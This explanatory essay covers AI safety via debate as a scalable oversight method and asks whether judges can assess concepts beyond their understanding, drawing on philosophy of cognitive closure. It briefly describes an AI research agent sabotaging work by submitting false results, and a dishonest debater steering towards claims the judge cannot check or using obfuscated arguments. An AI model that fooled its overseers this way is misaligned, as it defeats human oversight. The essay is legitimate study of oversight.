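# AI Debate and Concepts Beyond the Judge's Understanding

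## How debate lets a weak judge settle a hard question

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to give true answers even when the people training them cannot check those answers unaided. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, a judge decides who wins, and training rewards the winner. The judge is usually a person but can be a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method while at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

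They had in mind a common problem in AI training. Many tasks have no automatic test of success, so developers rely on people to say which outputs are good. That stops working once the outputs are too complicated for people to assess. Researchers call the search for a solution "scalable oversight", and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the leading method in the field. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has sketched how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research agent inside an AI company will not sabotage the company's work, for example by handing in false results.

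The hope is that debaters can narrow a question too large for the judge to a dispute over one part of it, then over a part of that part, until what remains is small enough for the judge to check directly. It is easy to see how this could work when the question is merely long. It is less clear what happens when the question depends on a concept that the judge does not have and cannot acquire, because one of the smaller parts may still depend on that concept.

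### The rules

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version as a game between two debaters, Alice and Bob:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each debater tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

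The judge's instructions can be as loose as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." A debater can win by exposing one flaw in what the other side said, even if the rest was persuasive. The debaters pick their own answers and can agree, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters have often changed this rule. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for instance, assigned the answers, so one debater always had to argue for the wrong one.

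The debate game is used during training. Afterwards, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without a debate. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a single debate gives no particular reason to believe the answer, but that a model trained for a long time to win debates should end up giving correct answers. The same model usually plays both sides, which keeps the debaters evenly matched. If Alice were much stronger, she might tell lies that Bob could not expose.

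### One path for the whole tree

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because of the weather. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has no argument left that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because switching concedes that Bali beats Alaska.

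This debate leaves out many considerations, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's mild summers. All the arguments and counterarguments that bear on a question form its debate tree. One debate follows a single path through the tree, from the question down to the final claim, a small claim that the judge must settle directly.

The judge can learn from a single path about the branches that nobody visited, because each debater chose its moves against an opponent who was trying to win. If Bob had a better objection to Alaska, he would have used it, so when he loses, the judge can infer that his other objections were no better.

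Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on all the ways the game could continue, which are far too many for anyone to examine. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, can propose a move that a beginner cannot assess. But if two copies of AlphaZero play out the game from that move, even the beginner can count the score at the end. The result is evidence about the opening move, and the beginner doesn't have to understand any of the moves to use it. How good the evidence is depends on the players' skill. Just as a game between two novices reveals very little about the best opening, a debate between systems that overlook the strongest replies reveals very little about the question.

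Debaters can handle a long argument in which each step depends on the one before by jumping to the middle. In an argument of a thousand steps, Alice states what she has established by step 500, and Bob picks the half he disputes. After ten such rounds, they have narrowed the dispute to a single step.

### Lying and refuting

The whole method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, they hope training will settle at a point where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could do better by changing its strategy alone (a Nash equilibrium). If the claim is false, the same training produces systems that are good at fooling the judge.

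"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example of why a liar might be at a disadvantage. Two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and that the centre of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims that it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another explanation that fits the same picture. Each debater may reveal one pixel, which cannot be faked, so the argument can end with a claim the judge can check. In informal games, the researchers found lying extremely difficult when the players knew what they were doing.

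These games are modest evidence because they were informal, the debaters were human, and the judge knew what cats, eyes and grass are. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

### Counting primes

In mathematics, the liar's disadvantage can be exact. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26, and the judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have the patience to test a hundred.

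The judge asks Alice to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range. Her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that figure in turn. In the table, the true count is in brackets after each of Alice's figures.

| Split | Alice must divide | Lower half | Upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 primes in 1–100 | 1–50: 15 (15) | 51–100: 11 (10) | 51–100 |
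| 2 | 11 primes in 51–100 | 51–75: 6 (6) | 76–100: 5 (4) | 76–100 |
| 3 | 5 primes in 76–100 | 76–88: 2 (2) | 89–100: 3 (2) | 89–100 |
| 4 | 3 primes in 89–100 | 89–94: 1 (1) | 95–100: 2 (1) | 95–100 |
| 5 | 2 primes in 95–100 | 95–97: 1 (1) | 98–100: 1 (0) | 98–100 |
| 6 | 1 prime in 98–100 | 98: 0 (0) | 99–100: 1 (0) | 99–100 |
| 7 | 1 prime in 99–100 | 99: 1 (0) | 100: 0 (0) | 99 |

After seven splits Alice is left claiming that 99 is prime. The judge works out that 99 is 9 × 11, and Bob wins.

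Hiding the extra prime somewhere else would not have helped Alice. If she had split 26 into 17 and 9, both figures would have been false and Bob could have attacked either. If she had said 25 at the start, every figure in an honest split would have been true, and a dishonest Bob would have ended up disputing something like whether 97 is prime.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the question. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and a debate over that total needs only 30 splits. Doubling the number of digits in the upper limit doubles the number of splits but roughly squares the work for the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite.

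Debate depends on decomposition, which means breaking a claim into smaller claims that together settle it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, another training method that depends on decomposition. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. In debate, the subquestions go instead to debaters who are each defending an answer to the main question, and the debaters pursue only the disputed branch.

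### How far debate reaches in theory

To find out how hard a question debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that must run in polynomial time. This means the number of steps it takes can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this limit as a rough formal definition of feasible computation. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

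Suppose first that only Alice speaks. She can offer a piece of evidence $x$, and the judge $H$ checks it against the question $q$. This covers problems like a sudoku, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. Now let Bob reply with $y$. Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every possible reply:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

Each turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE.

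PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computer takes. The time can be enormous because the computer can reuse its memory. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory can pass through up to 2<sup>1000</sup> states before it repeats itself. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns lies in PSPACE, and so does counting primes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will pick the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

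The halving trick from the prime example shows why. Alice says what the machine's memory contains halfway through its run, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They then repeat this on that half. Even for a run of 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, 1,000 halvings narrow their disagreement to one step, which the judge checks.

The judge does not need to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for these problems the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They put it at around 20 for a question a million bits long, which is the base-2 logarithm of a million, but the theorem allows for a constant multiple, so some problems could take several times as many. In their construction, Alice writes out every step of the judge's own computation, Bob points to one step, and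 the judge checks it with a single elementary logical operation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that letting the debaters cross-examine each other expands the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which most computer scientists believe is larger.

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only", and there are good reasons to be cautious about applying them to people. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2018 guarantee is for debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited power and can run into obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. The theorem also allows the judge to be chosen to suit each problem, whereas someone training an AI system has to use the human judges available.

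### The claim at the end of the path

In OpenAI's summary, *AI safety via debate* (2018), the debaters move to simpler and simpler disputes, "eventually reaching a claim that is simple enough for direct judging". Everything above assumes that every path through the debate tree ends in a claim the judge can settle.

In the prime example, the assumption holds for two reasons. Counts of primes add up, so if a total is wrong, at least one of its parts is wrong too. The judge also knows what a prime is. A judge who did not could have followed all seven splits and checked every sum, but could not have said who was right about 99 until someone explained what "prime" means. That explanation takes one sentence, but Irving and colleagues expect sophisticated arguments to depend on concepts that the judge cannot understand. If people can apply such a concept mechanically, the judge can check that the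 debaters followed the procedure, but a lot of human reasoning uses concepts that nobody knows how to formalise.

Mathematical models of debate do not show whether a person can judge the final claim, because they assume it. Li and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question, and they report that all earlier theoretical work on debate does the same. But a person may only be able to guess when the final claim is about something they cannot grasp. OpenAI conceded in 2018 that people might not be smart enough to judge well even after the debaters had reached the simplest facts in dispute.

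A debate could go wrong if even one line of argument leads to a claim that the judge cannot check. The debaters choose where the argument goes, so a dishonest debater who is losing on every checkable point has a reason to steer towards that claim.

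## What it means for a concept to be beyond a judge

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn listed six assumptions that he thought debate depended on. One was that judges can in principle understand the concept at issue. He suspected that some concepts might be too hard for a particular mind, even when broken into parts. He was not sure that anyone understands string theory or high-dimensional probability distributions well enough to judge a debate about them with confidence. He could also imagine that a concept obvious to a future AI system would be too hard for even the smartest people.

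In his main example, a time traveller has to convince a judge living in 1800 that the statement "Today I played Fortnite" (an online video game) is true, while an equally well-informed opponent argues that it is false. The judge would have to accept that electricity, computers and the internet exist.

Hobbhahn drew two worries from this. The first was that the explanation might take too long, which would break his separate assumption that a concept divides into parts the judge can check in a reasonable time. The second was that the judge might be unable to understand the concept however well it was explained, and he asked readers to imagine a judge from 1800 of well below average intelligence. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a judge above a certain level of ability could come to understand any concept through debate. Hobbhahn then dropped his objection in principle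 but kept the practical objection that debate could run into trouble on problems that take many generations to explain.

Fortnite is a poor example of a concept that a mind cannot form. People in 1800 had the same kind of brain as people today, and children now easily learn what a video game is. A typical judge from 1800 lacks the vocabulary, and the debaters may not have time to teach it. High-dimensional distributions raise a different problem, because nobody can picture a thousand dimensions, yet statisticians routinely calculate with them. Whether statisticians understand these distributions depends on what "understand" means.

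*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another, who can then use it to solve a task. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to identify birds. On this definition, a judge grasps a concept if the judge can apply it correctly to new cases, whether or not the judge can picture it.

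### Five limits on a judge

Even a fair and careful judge can run into any of five limits, each of which needs a different remedy.

The simplest way for a concept to be beyond a judge is for the judge to lack information. Suppose the debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about whether it came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. If the judge would answer correctly after seeing the coin, with no further help, then only information was missing.

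Experimenters can create this limit by hiding a text or a picture from the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed this as a stand-in for debaters who are cleverer than the judge, using debaters who only know more. The stand-in is imperfect because hiding information "leaves the judge's reasoning abilities intact", as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes. A judge who has not read a story faces an information gap, while one who has read it and still cannot follow the debaters' reasoning about it faces an ability gap. Debate might close the information gap without reducing the ability gap. Ability gaps are also harder to produce in an experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) to capture more than a difference in information, but the gap between debaters and judges was narrow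 among the proprietary models.

A judge who has every relevant fact may still not know what the words in a debate mean. One sentence can explain "prime", but other terms take much longer to teach. A mathematics student may study for years before meeting schemes, which are basic objects in modern algebraic geometry. A researcher can test whether a judge can learn a concept by teaching it and then setting problems the judge has not seen.

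Schut and colleagues ran a test like this with four chess grandmasters, using concepts extracted from AlphaZero, which taught itself chess. Each player first looked for the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for those positions, and then tried new positions involving the same concepts. The players' scores, measured by agreement with AlphaZero, rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. The samples were small, and the last gain amounts to one more correct answer out of sixteen. Schut and colleagues also kept only concepts they could teach to another AI program, so the grandmasters never saw the ones that might have been hardest to learn. Still, the results suggest that people can learn at least some concepts that a machine found without human help.

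Sometimes a judge has the facts and the concepts but runs out of time. Suppose the question is whether a company's 200,000 invoices add up to the total in its accounts. At ten seconds an invoice, checking would take about fourteen weeks of full-time work. We can test whether time is the limit by giving the same judge more hours with the same material. Debate is well suited to this limit because the debaters can narrow the dispute to a single invoice.

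Working memory, the amount a person can keep in mind at once, is a separate limit. Few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, even with a whole afternoon, but many can do it on paper. Letting the judge take notes without allowing more time therefore tests whether working memory is the obstacle. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory such a judge can still be good enough, just as a beginner can check a game of Go one move at a time. But they warn that people who judge this way may make more mistakes. Notes also help only if the reasoning divides into pieces that make sense separately.

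Finally, a judge may be unable to form the concept at all. As far as anyone knows, no training would get a dog to understand what a prime number is. The missing concept could also be a way of reasoning. Irving and colleagues give the analogy of a judge who does not understand probabilistic reasoning and so may be unable to see how separate lines of evidence combine. More complex arguments might depend on methods of reasoning that no one alive today is familiar with, and a debater who wanted to use them would first have to convince the judge that they were sound.

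It is hard to establish that a judge cannot form a concept, because other explanations for the judge's failure have to be ruled out first. The judge must be given the missing information, the vocabulary, more time and notes, and still do no better than chance on new cases. Even then, a better teacher might have succeeded. When Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters chess concepts from AlphaZero, one player found AlphaZero's move in a position before the lesson, but afterwards missed it in another position involving the same concept. The researchers thought that the player had not learned the concept, and that it might be inherently difficult and need more examples, but the failed lesson cannot show whether more examples would have worked. Anyone who thinks a concept is permanently closed to human beings needs an argument about how human minds work, such as Colin McGinn's case for cognitive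 closure, in which a mind's make-up prevents it from ever forming a given concept or grasping a given theory.

### Truths that nobody can establish

Suppose nobody looked at the coin before it rolled into the sea. It landed either heads or tails, but no trace of the result remains, so the debaters know no more about it than the judge does. Mathematics has comparable cases. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, nobody can use them to prove or disprove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. And no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop.

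Cases where the debaters don't know the answer either are no objection to debate in particular, since debate is supposed to let a judge benefit from what the debaters know. An honest debater would say that nobody can tell, and Irving and colleagues want judges to reward that admission, provided the debater can successfully argue that the answer is unknown.

Even when the standard axioms of set theory can't settle a question, such as the continuum hypothesis, a debater may still understand something that the judge may be unable to check. The proof that the axioms leave the continuum hypothesis open uses difficult concepts of its own.

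### Beyond which judge?

Whether a concept is beyond a judge depends on the judge. A four-year-old cannot follow an argument about compound interest but may be teaching it at thirty. A cardiologist can settle a dispute about a heart scan when a lawyer could only guess. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an early proposal for testing debate with human participants, gives medical malpractice as an example of a question that may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions may need more kinds of expertise than any one person has.

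Training and teamwork can help a judge understand more concepts. The same paper cites encouraging research on forecasting, in which brief training in probability improved people's predictions even a year or two later, and the best forecasters did better still in teams. It proposes looking for "superjudges" in a similar way.

A team helps most when its members know different things. If they all lack the same concept, adding more members may not help. Condorcet's jury theorem, which the paper also mentions, shows this for majority votes. If eleven judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. That falls to about 25% if each judge is right only 40% of the time. If each judge is guessing, the majority is right half the time.

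Software can also expand what a judge can check. With a calculator, a judge can check a multiplication that nobody could do mentally. But if the software is an advanced AI system, somebody has to find out whether its answers are true, which is the original problem again. It makes sense to count software as part of the judge only when people have reasons to trust it that do not depend on the debate.

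### In principle and in practice

Hobbhahn's two worries correspond to two ways a question can be beyond a judge. These are easier to state exactly once we have said what it takes for a debate to lead a judge *reliably* to the right verdict.

A reliable judge must correctly answer a set of similar questions with different answers, even when the dishonest debater argues as well as possible. One correct verdict doesn't establish reliability, because a judge who always answers "yes" is right whenever the answer is yes.

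Take a judge $J$ and a set of questions like this. Let $p_J(q, c)$ be the probability that $J$ reaches the right verdict on question $q$ when both debaters play as well as they can and the whole debate, including the debaters' own computation, costs at most $c$. Choose a required level of reliability $r$, say 95%. The smallest budget that is large enough is

$$c^* = \min\{c : p_J(q, c) \ge r \text{ for every } q \text{ in the set}\}$$

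If no such budget exists, the questions are beyond the judge in principle, because no debate, however long, would reliably lead this judge to the right verdict. If $c^*$ exists but exceeds the time or computation available, the questions are beyond the judge in practice.

Any teaching the debaters do counts as part of the debate. If a judge has a week and the necessary concept takes ten years to learn, the question is beyond that judge only in practice. A question about a coin that stays hidden is beyond the judge in principle, even though the judge isn't missing any concept. The remedy in that case is to change the rules so that the debaters can reveal the coin.

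Time and notes can help a judge carry out a check correctly, but they don't strengthen a check that is too weak. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which analyses a person questioning a single AI model, separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a judge who cannot grasp the concept of a prime tests whether a number is prime by checking only that it is odd. The judge may do this perfectly every time and will still accept 99 as prime.

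The distinction also matters for what counts as success. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* considers defining the right answer as the one a person would give if they had help with their biases, access to all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as they wanted. That would solve the problems of missing information and lack of time. But if human minds cannot form some concepts, even this idealised person could get a question wrong.

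### The argument against debate

The worry about concepts can take the form of an argument with three premises:

Some true answers depend on a concept the judge cannot come to grasp. A judge who does not grasp the concept cannot tell which side is honest on claims that use it, and those claims cannot be broken down into ones the judge can settle. Debate therefore cannot reliably reward the true answer.

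Suppose Alice gives a true answer that depends on such a concept. To defend it, she has to make claims that use the concept, and Bob disputes one of them. She can try to break that claim into smaller ones, but by premise (3) the judge will be unable to settle at least one of these, and Bob can dispute that one. If the debate instead stays with the original claim, by premise (2) the judge cannot tell which debater is honest. Either way, the judge has to decide on some other basis, such as which debater sounds more confident. Alice may still win some of these debates, but not because her answer is true, and training will reward whatever sways the judge.

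Here, an answer "depends" on the concept only if every adequate defence of the answer uses it. If Alice could defend the same answer without the concept, she would do that instead. The conclusion applies only to answers that depend on the concept in this sense, so debate could still work well on other questions even if all three premises are true.

Someone who rejects premise (1) thinks that the judge could learn any concept that a true answer depends on. This might be true of human adults, though not of dogs. If so, the person from 1800 would be a good model for the hardest cases, since that person is ignorant but able to learn. But this would not be enough to show that debate works, because teaching the judge might take centuries.

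Rejecting premise (2) means holding that a judge can assess claims without understanding them. Suppose a debater says that every Lie group is a manifold, and later that one particular Lie group is not. A judge who has never heard of Lie groups or manifolds can still see that the two statements contradict each other. Shah similarly replied that the person from 1800 only has to find the claim that electricity exists more plausible than its denial. This view has difficulty with a liar who is careful to be consistent and plausible.

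One can also accept that some concepts are beyond the judge but reject premise (3), on the grounds that claims using those concepts can always be broken down into claims the judge can settle. This happens in Go, where the beginner only has to count the score because the rules determine who has won. Someone who rejects premise (3) for string theory has to explain what would take the place of those rules.

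A weaker version of the argument replaces premise (3) with a claim about resources:

> (3′) The breakdown exists but is too long to use.

The conclusion also weakens to the claim that debate cannot reliably reward the true answer with the time and computation available. This is close to the worry Hobbhahn still had.

(3′) is true only if the path a debate takes through the debate tree is too long or the debaters can't find the right moves in the time they have. A huge tree is not enough, because a debate follows only one path through it. Faster computers or a better way of arguing could therefore make (3′) false for a question where it is true today. If premise (3) is true of a given judge, it stays true however much computing power the debaters have.

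## Whether some truths are closed to human minds

Philosophers argued about a general form of premise (1) long before anyone proposed AI safety via debate. They ask whether there are truths that no human could ever understand, however patiently they were taught. If there are, some questions would be beyond every human judge. Otherwise, developers could hope to find a judge able to grasp any given concept.

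### Mysteries and unthinkable thoughts

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides the things that puzzle people into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve even if nobody has yet, and mysteries, which humans can never solve although a differently built mind might find them easy. Chomsky thinks people do science with a particular set of mental abilities, and that these have limits for the same reason they have strengths. He argues that a mind without limits would have no internal structure and so could achieve nothing by inquiry. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, report that he considers it a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology that human cognition has limits.

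The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a broader claim in 1983 that does not depend on evolution. He argued that any finite thinking system has some built-in structure that constrains what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He dismissed the idea of a mind without such bounds as incoherent. On his view, an advanced AI system would have limits too, though perhaps different ones from people's.

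The philosopher Thomas Nagel starts from realism, the view that what exists does not depend on what anyone can conceive. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he considers a species whose members all have the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old human. They could never understand general relativity, but it would still be true. If one member suspected that some truths were beyond the whole species, that member would be right. Nagel sees no reason why other beings could not understand truths that we never could, just as we understand truths that this species cannot. His argument shows that some truths could be beyond us, but he does not say which, if any, are.

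### McGinn's argument about consciousness

Colin McGinn went further in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), arguing that human beings will never understand how the brain produces consciousness.

McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Closure is relative to the kind of mind. Armadillos, for example, cannot solve problems in elementary arithmetic, but people can. Being unable to perceive something does not imply closure to it, since nobody can see X-rays, yet physicists have a good concept of them.

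McGinn describes a "Humean mind" to show what closure might be like from the inside. The name comes from David Hume's theory that all ideas are copies of sense impressions. Such a mind could not form the concept of anything it could not perceive, so it could never understand an explanation that mentioned atoms. It might still notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature, and be permanently puzzled about why.

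His argument that people are in a similar position with consciousness has six steps:

1. The brain produces consciousness by natural means. It must therefore have some property, P, that explains how.
2. People can look for P in two ways, by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience does not reveal P. Introspection acquaints someone with a pain, but not with the way the pain depends on the brain.
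4. Observing the brain does not reveal P either. The senses present things in space, with shapes, sizes and positions, and no spatial property seems able to explain why there is any experience at all.
5. Scientists cannot infer P from what they observe. They form concepts of unobservable things by extending concepts of observable ones, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. Physical observations call only for physical explanations, so this method never reaches P.
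6. P is therefore closed to human minds.

McGinn also argues that nobody could understand a complete theory of consciousness. Such a theory would explain what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. Understanding it would require a concept of the bat's experience, and he thinks nobody can form this concept without having such experiences.

He does not think more intelligence would help. Our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still fail if they formed concepts the same way we do. His claim therefore threatens debate more than a claim that the problem is very hard, because a cleverer human judge would be no better off.

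The argument has a gap at step 2. McGinn concedes that mathematical concepts seem to come from neither perception nor introspection. He uses this to describe a mind that might solve the problem by thinking about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers. But if people already have a third way of forming concepts, he needs to explain why they could not use it here.

McGinn's support for step 4 is also weak. He asks readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. But failing to imagine an explanation is poor evidence that nobody could understand it. Arias Domínguez (2019) writes in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* ("Cognitive closure remains open") that McGinn himself acknowledges that the thesis expresses an intuition and is not properly an argument.

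McGinn has also changed his mind about which puzzles are closed to human minds. In 1989 he treated free will differently from consciousness because he considered the concept of free will incoherent. By 1993 he was listing it among the problems whose answers human minds cannot reach, according to *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017). If the leading advocate of closure can classify the same puzzle in both ways, we cannot tell from being baffled by a puzzle whether its answer is out of reach or the question is confused.

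### From rats to people

A more common argument for human limits is an induction from other animals. Suppose a rat in a maze has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth and so on) and left at all the others. Chomsky argues that no rat will ever learn this rule, although rats are good at many other mazes. Rats have this limit because of how their brains evolved. Human brains also evolved, so there must be concepts that we can't learn either.

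The psychologist Steven Pinker has given an evolutionary reason to expect that some truths are closed to human minds. Natural selection disfavors wasteful traits, and our ancestors could spread their genes without the brainpower to understand the universe at large.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring a shared kind of limit from a shared origin. People and rats are both evolved animals, but people have language, writing and mathematics, and the induction works only if these make no difference to which concepts a creature can acquire. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) warns that people often start from the fact that human nature constrains science and draw the "unwarranted conclusion" that parts of the world are closed to us.

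Boudry and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story about alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens observe that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and report that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics unless their biology changes. The report would have been wrong, because humans have come to understand both with little change in their biology.

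That story shows that a forecast based on biology can fail, but not that human understanding has no limits. A list of strange things that people eventually understood is a biased sample, because it can't include a subject that no human could conceive of.

Boudry and colleagues report that some philosophers draw the opposite lesson from evolution. These philosophers argue that humans survived by understanding the world, so we should expect it to be intelligible to us. This argument is no stronger than the induction from rats. Survival required some understanding of weather and predators, but that gives us no reason to expect to understand most of physics.

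Premise (1) also requires that the limit affect questions people want answered, not just exist. For example, being unable to grasp prime numbers does a rat no harm outside Chomsky's maze.

### Whether the judge can understand the question

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a hostile review of McGinn's book on consciousness, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) accepted that some phenomena might forever defy human understanding. But he objected that the usual examples do not resemble our situation. A monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, so it is not baffled, whereas people do understand questions about consciousness. Dennett argued that to make a convincing case, McGinn should give an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

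McGinn had already offered some possible examples. The Humean mind can see that something needs explaining but cannot conceive of the explanation, and he supposes that children are often in this position for a while. He also mentions people blind from birth, who he says cannot grasp what it is like to see red. None of these quite meets the demand, because the Humean mind is imaginary, children outgrow the limitation, and Dennett complained that McGinn had merely assumed the limits on what blind people can conceive.

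Dennett's demand fits debate in one respect, because a person who puts a question to an AI system normally understands the question. But it is too strong in another respect, because premise (1) is about what it takes to defend an answer, and the answer itself can be easy to understand. Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds could ask whether a bridge will hold and understand the answer "no", but they might never be able to follow the engineering behind it. Some human adults have lasting intellectual disabilities that put them in much the same position, so premise (1) is plausible for some human judges. Whether the most able adults could ever be in that position is still an open question.

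Dennett's other argument starts from a claim that Chomsky and Fodor both accept, that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. He asks why, then, people should be unable to understand the sentences that express the solution to a mystery.

A defender of closure can answer that an infinite set can still leave things out. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers, but 3 is not among them. Similarly, a finite vocabulary yields infinitely many sentences, but a sentence that needs a concept from outside the vocabulary may not be among them. People can learn new words, so the dispute is about whether they could learn any word they might need.

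According to Dennett, Fodor held that people never acquire new concepts by learning a language, because every concept they will ever express is already in the brain at birth. Dennett found this absurd because it implies that Aristotle had the concept of an aeroplane but never used it. But even if Fodor was right, his view gives little support to premise (1). If people in ancient Greece already had the concepts of aeroplanes and electrons, a judge might already have whatever other concepts they will need.

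### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the inference from the limits of animal minds to limits on human ones. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He thinks that believing parts of the world are beyond human explanation is much like believing in the supernatural.

Deutsch thinks that the ability to create explanations is universal, much as modern computers are. Early calculating machines could each do only a few kinds of task. A universal computer, such as an ordinary laptop, can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A better computer has more speed and storage, but it can't do new kinds of computation. Similarly, a person may be too slow or too forgetful to follow an explanation, but machines can supply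 extra speed and memory. This view is close to that of a universality threshold, a level of ability above which a reasoner can work through anything, given enough time and help.

If Deutsch is right, premise (1) is false for human judges, and only the limits of time and memory remain. Boudry and colleagues make the same comparison more cautiously, suggesting that other animals might be limited in the way an adding machine is, while human thought can be extended indefinitely.

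The comparison does weaken Fodor's argument. A computer's fixed structure does not restrict it to a fixed set of programs, so Fodor would need a further argument to show that a brain's structure restricts it to a fixed set of concepts.

It is less clear that the comparison supports Deutsch's own conclusion. Someone with a pencil and unlimited paper and time could carry out any program by hand, so in that sense people are already universal computers. But carrying out a program is different from understanding what it does. A clerk who worked through every step of AlphaZero's calculations would produce excellent moves and might learn nothing about chess. Deutsch's conclusion requires that people can understand anything that can be understood, but the mathematics of computing shows only that they can follow any program's instructions.

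McGinn had rejected a similar view in 1989, that a creature capable of reason can extend it to every concept. His counterexample was the bat's experience. He considers such experiences simple, but thinks we lack the right kind of mind to conceive of them. Even if he is right, this may matter little to debate, because a judge can settle whether a bat will avoid a wire in the dark without knowing how echolocation feels.

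### Brains with and without help

Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick object that arguments for closure usually consider a single brain working alone. They do not claim that people can understand everything.

Boudry and colleagues compare thought with eyesight. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have built instruments that turn it into something they can see, so it is beyond human perception only if the instruments don't count. Writing, mathematics and computers extend thought similarly. Dennett had made a related point about long division, which he thought a human brain could not grasp without pencil and paper or some similar aid. Working with other people also extends thought. Probably no single physicist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but physicists collectively do.

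If there is a limit to what people can understand, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to take more and more effort without ever reaching a point where it had to stop. They conclude that the burden of proof is on McGinn, who would have to show that no combination of aids, including those nobody has yet invented, would bring people any closer to understanding consciousness. They also find his position paradoxical, because to know that consciousness is out of reach, he would need to know more about it than his own theory allows.

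McGinn's argument contains a partial answer. Instruments supply more observations of the brain, but he claims that no such observation, however detailed, would lead to P. A defender of closure could also point out that nobody can show that future inventions would be enough, just as nobody can survey them all to show that they would fail. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn's argument for closure fails, and they accept that they have not proved human minds to be open to everything.

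They are also optimistic about what humanity can come to understand over centuries, whereas a judge is one person or a small panel with a deadline. Debate could still help when understanding of a theory is spread across a thousand specialists, provided the debaters can narrow the dispute to one field and a judge from that field decides it.

### Finding, understanding and being satisfied

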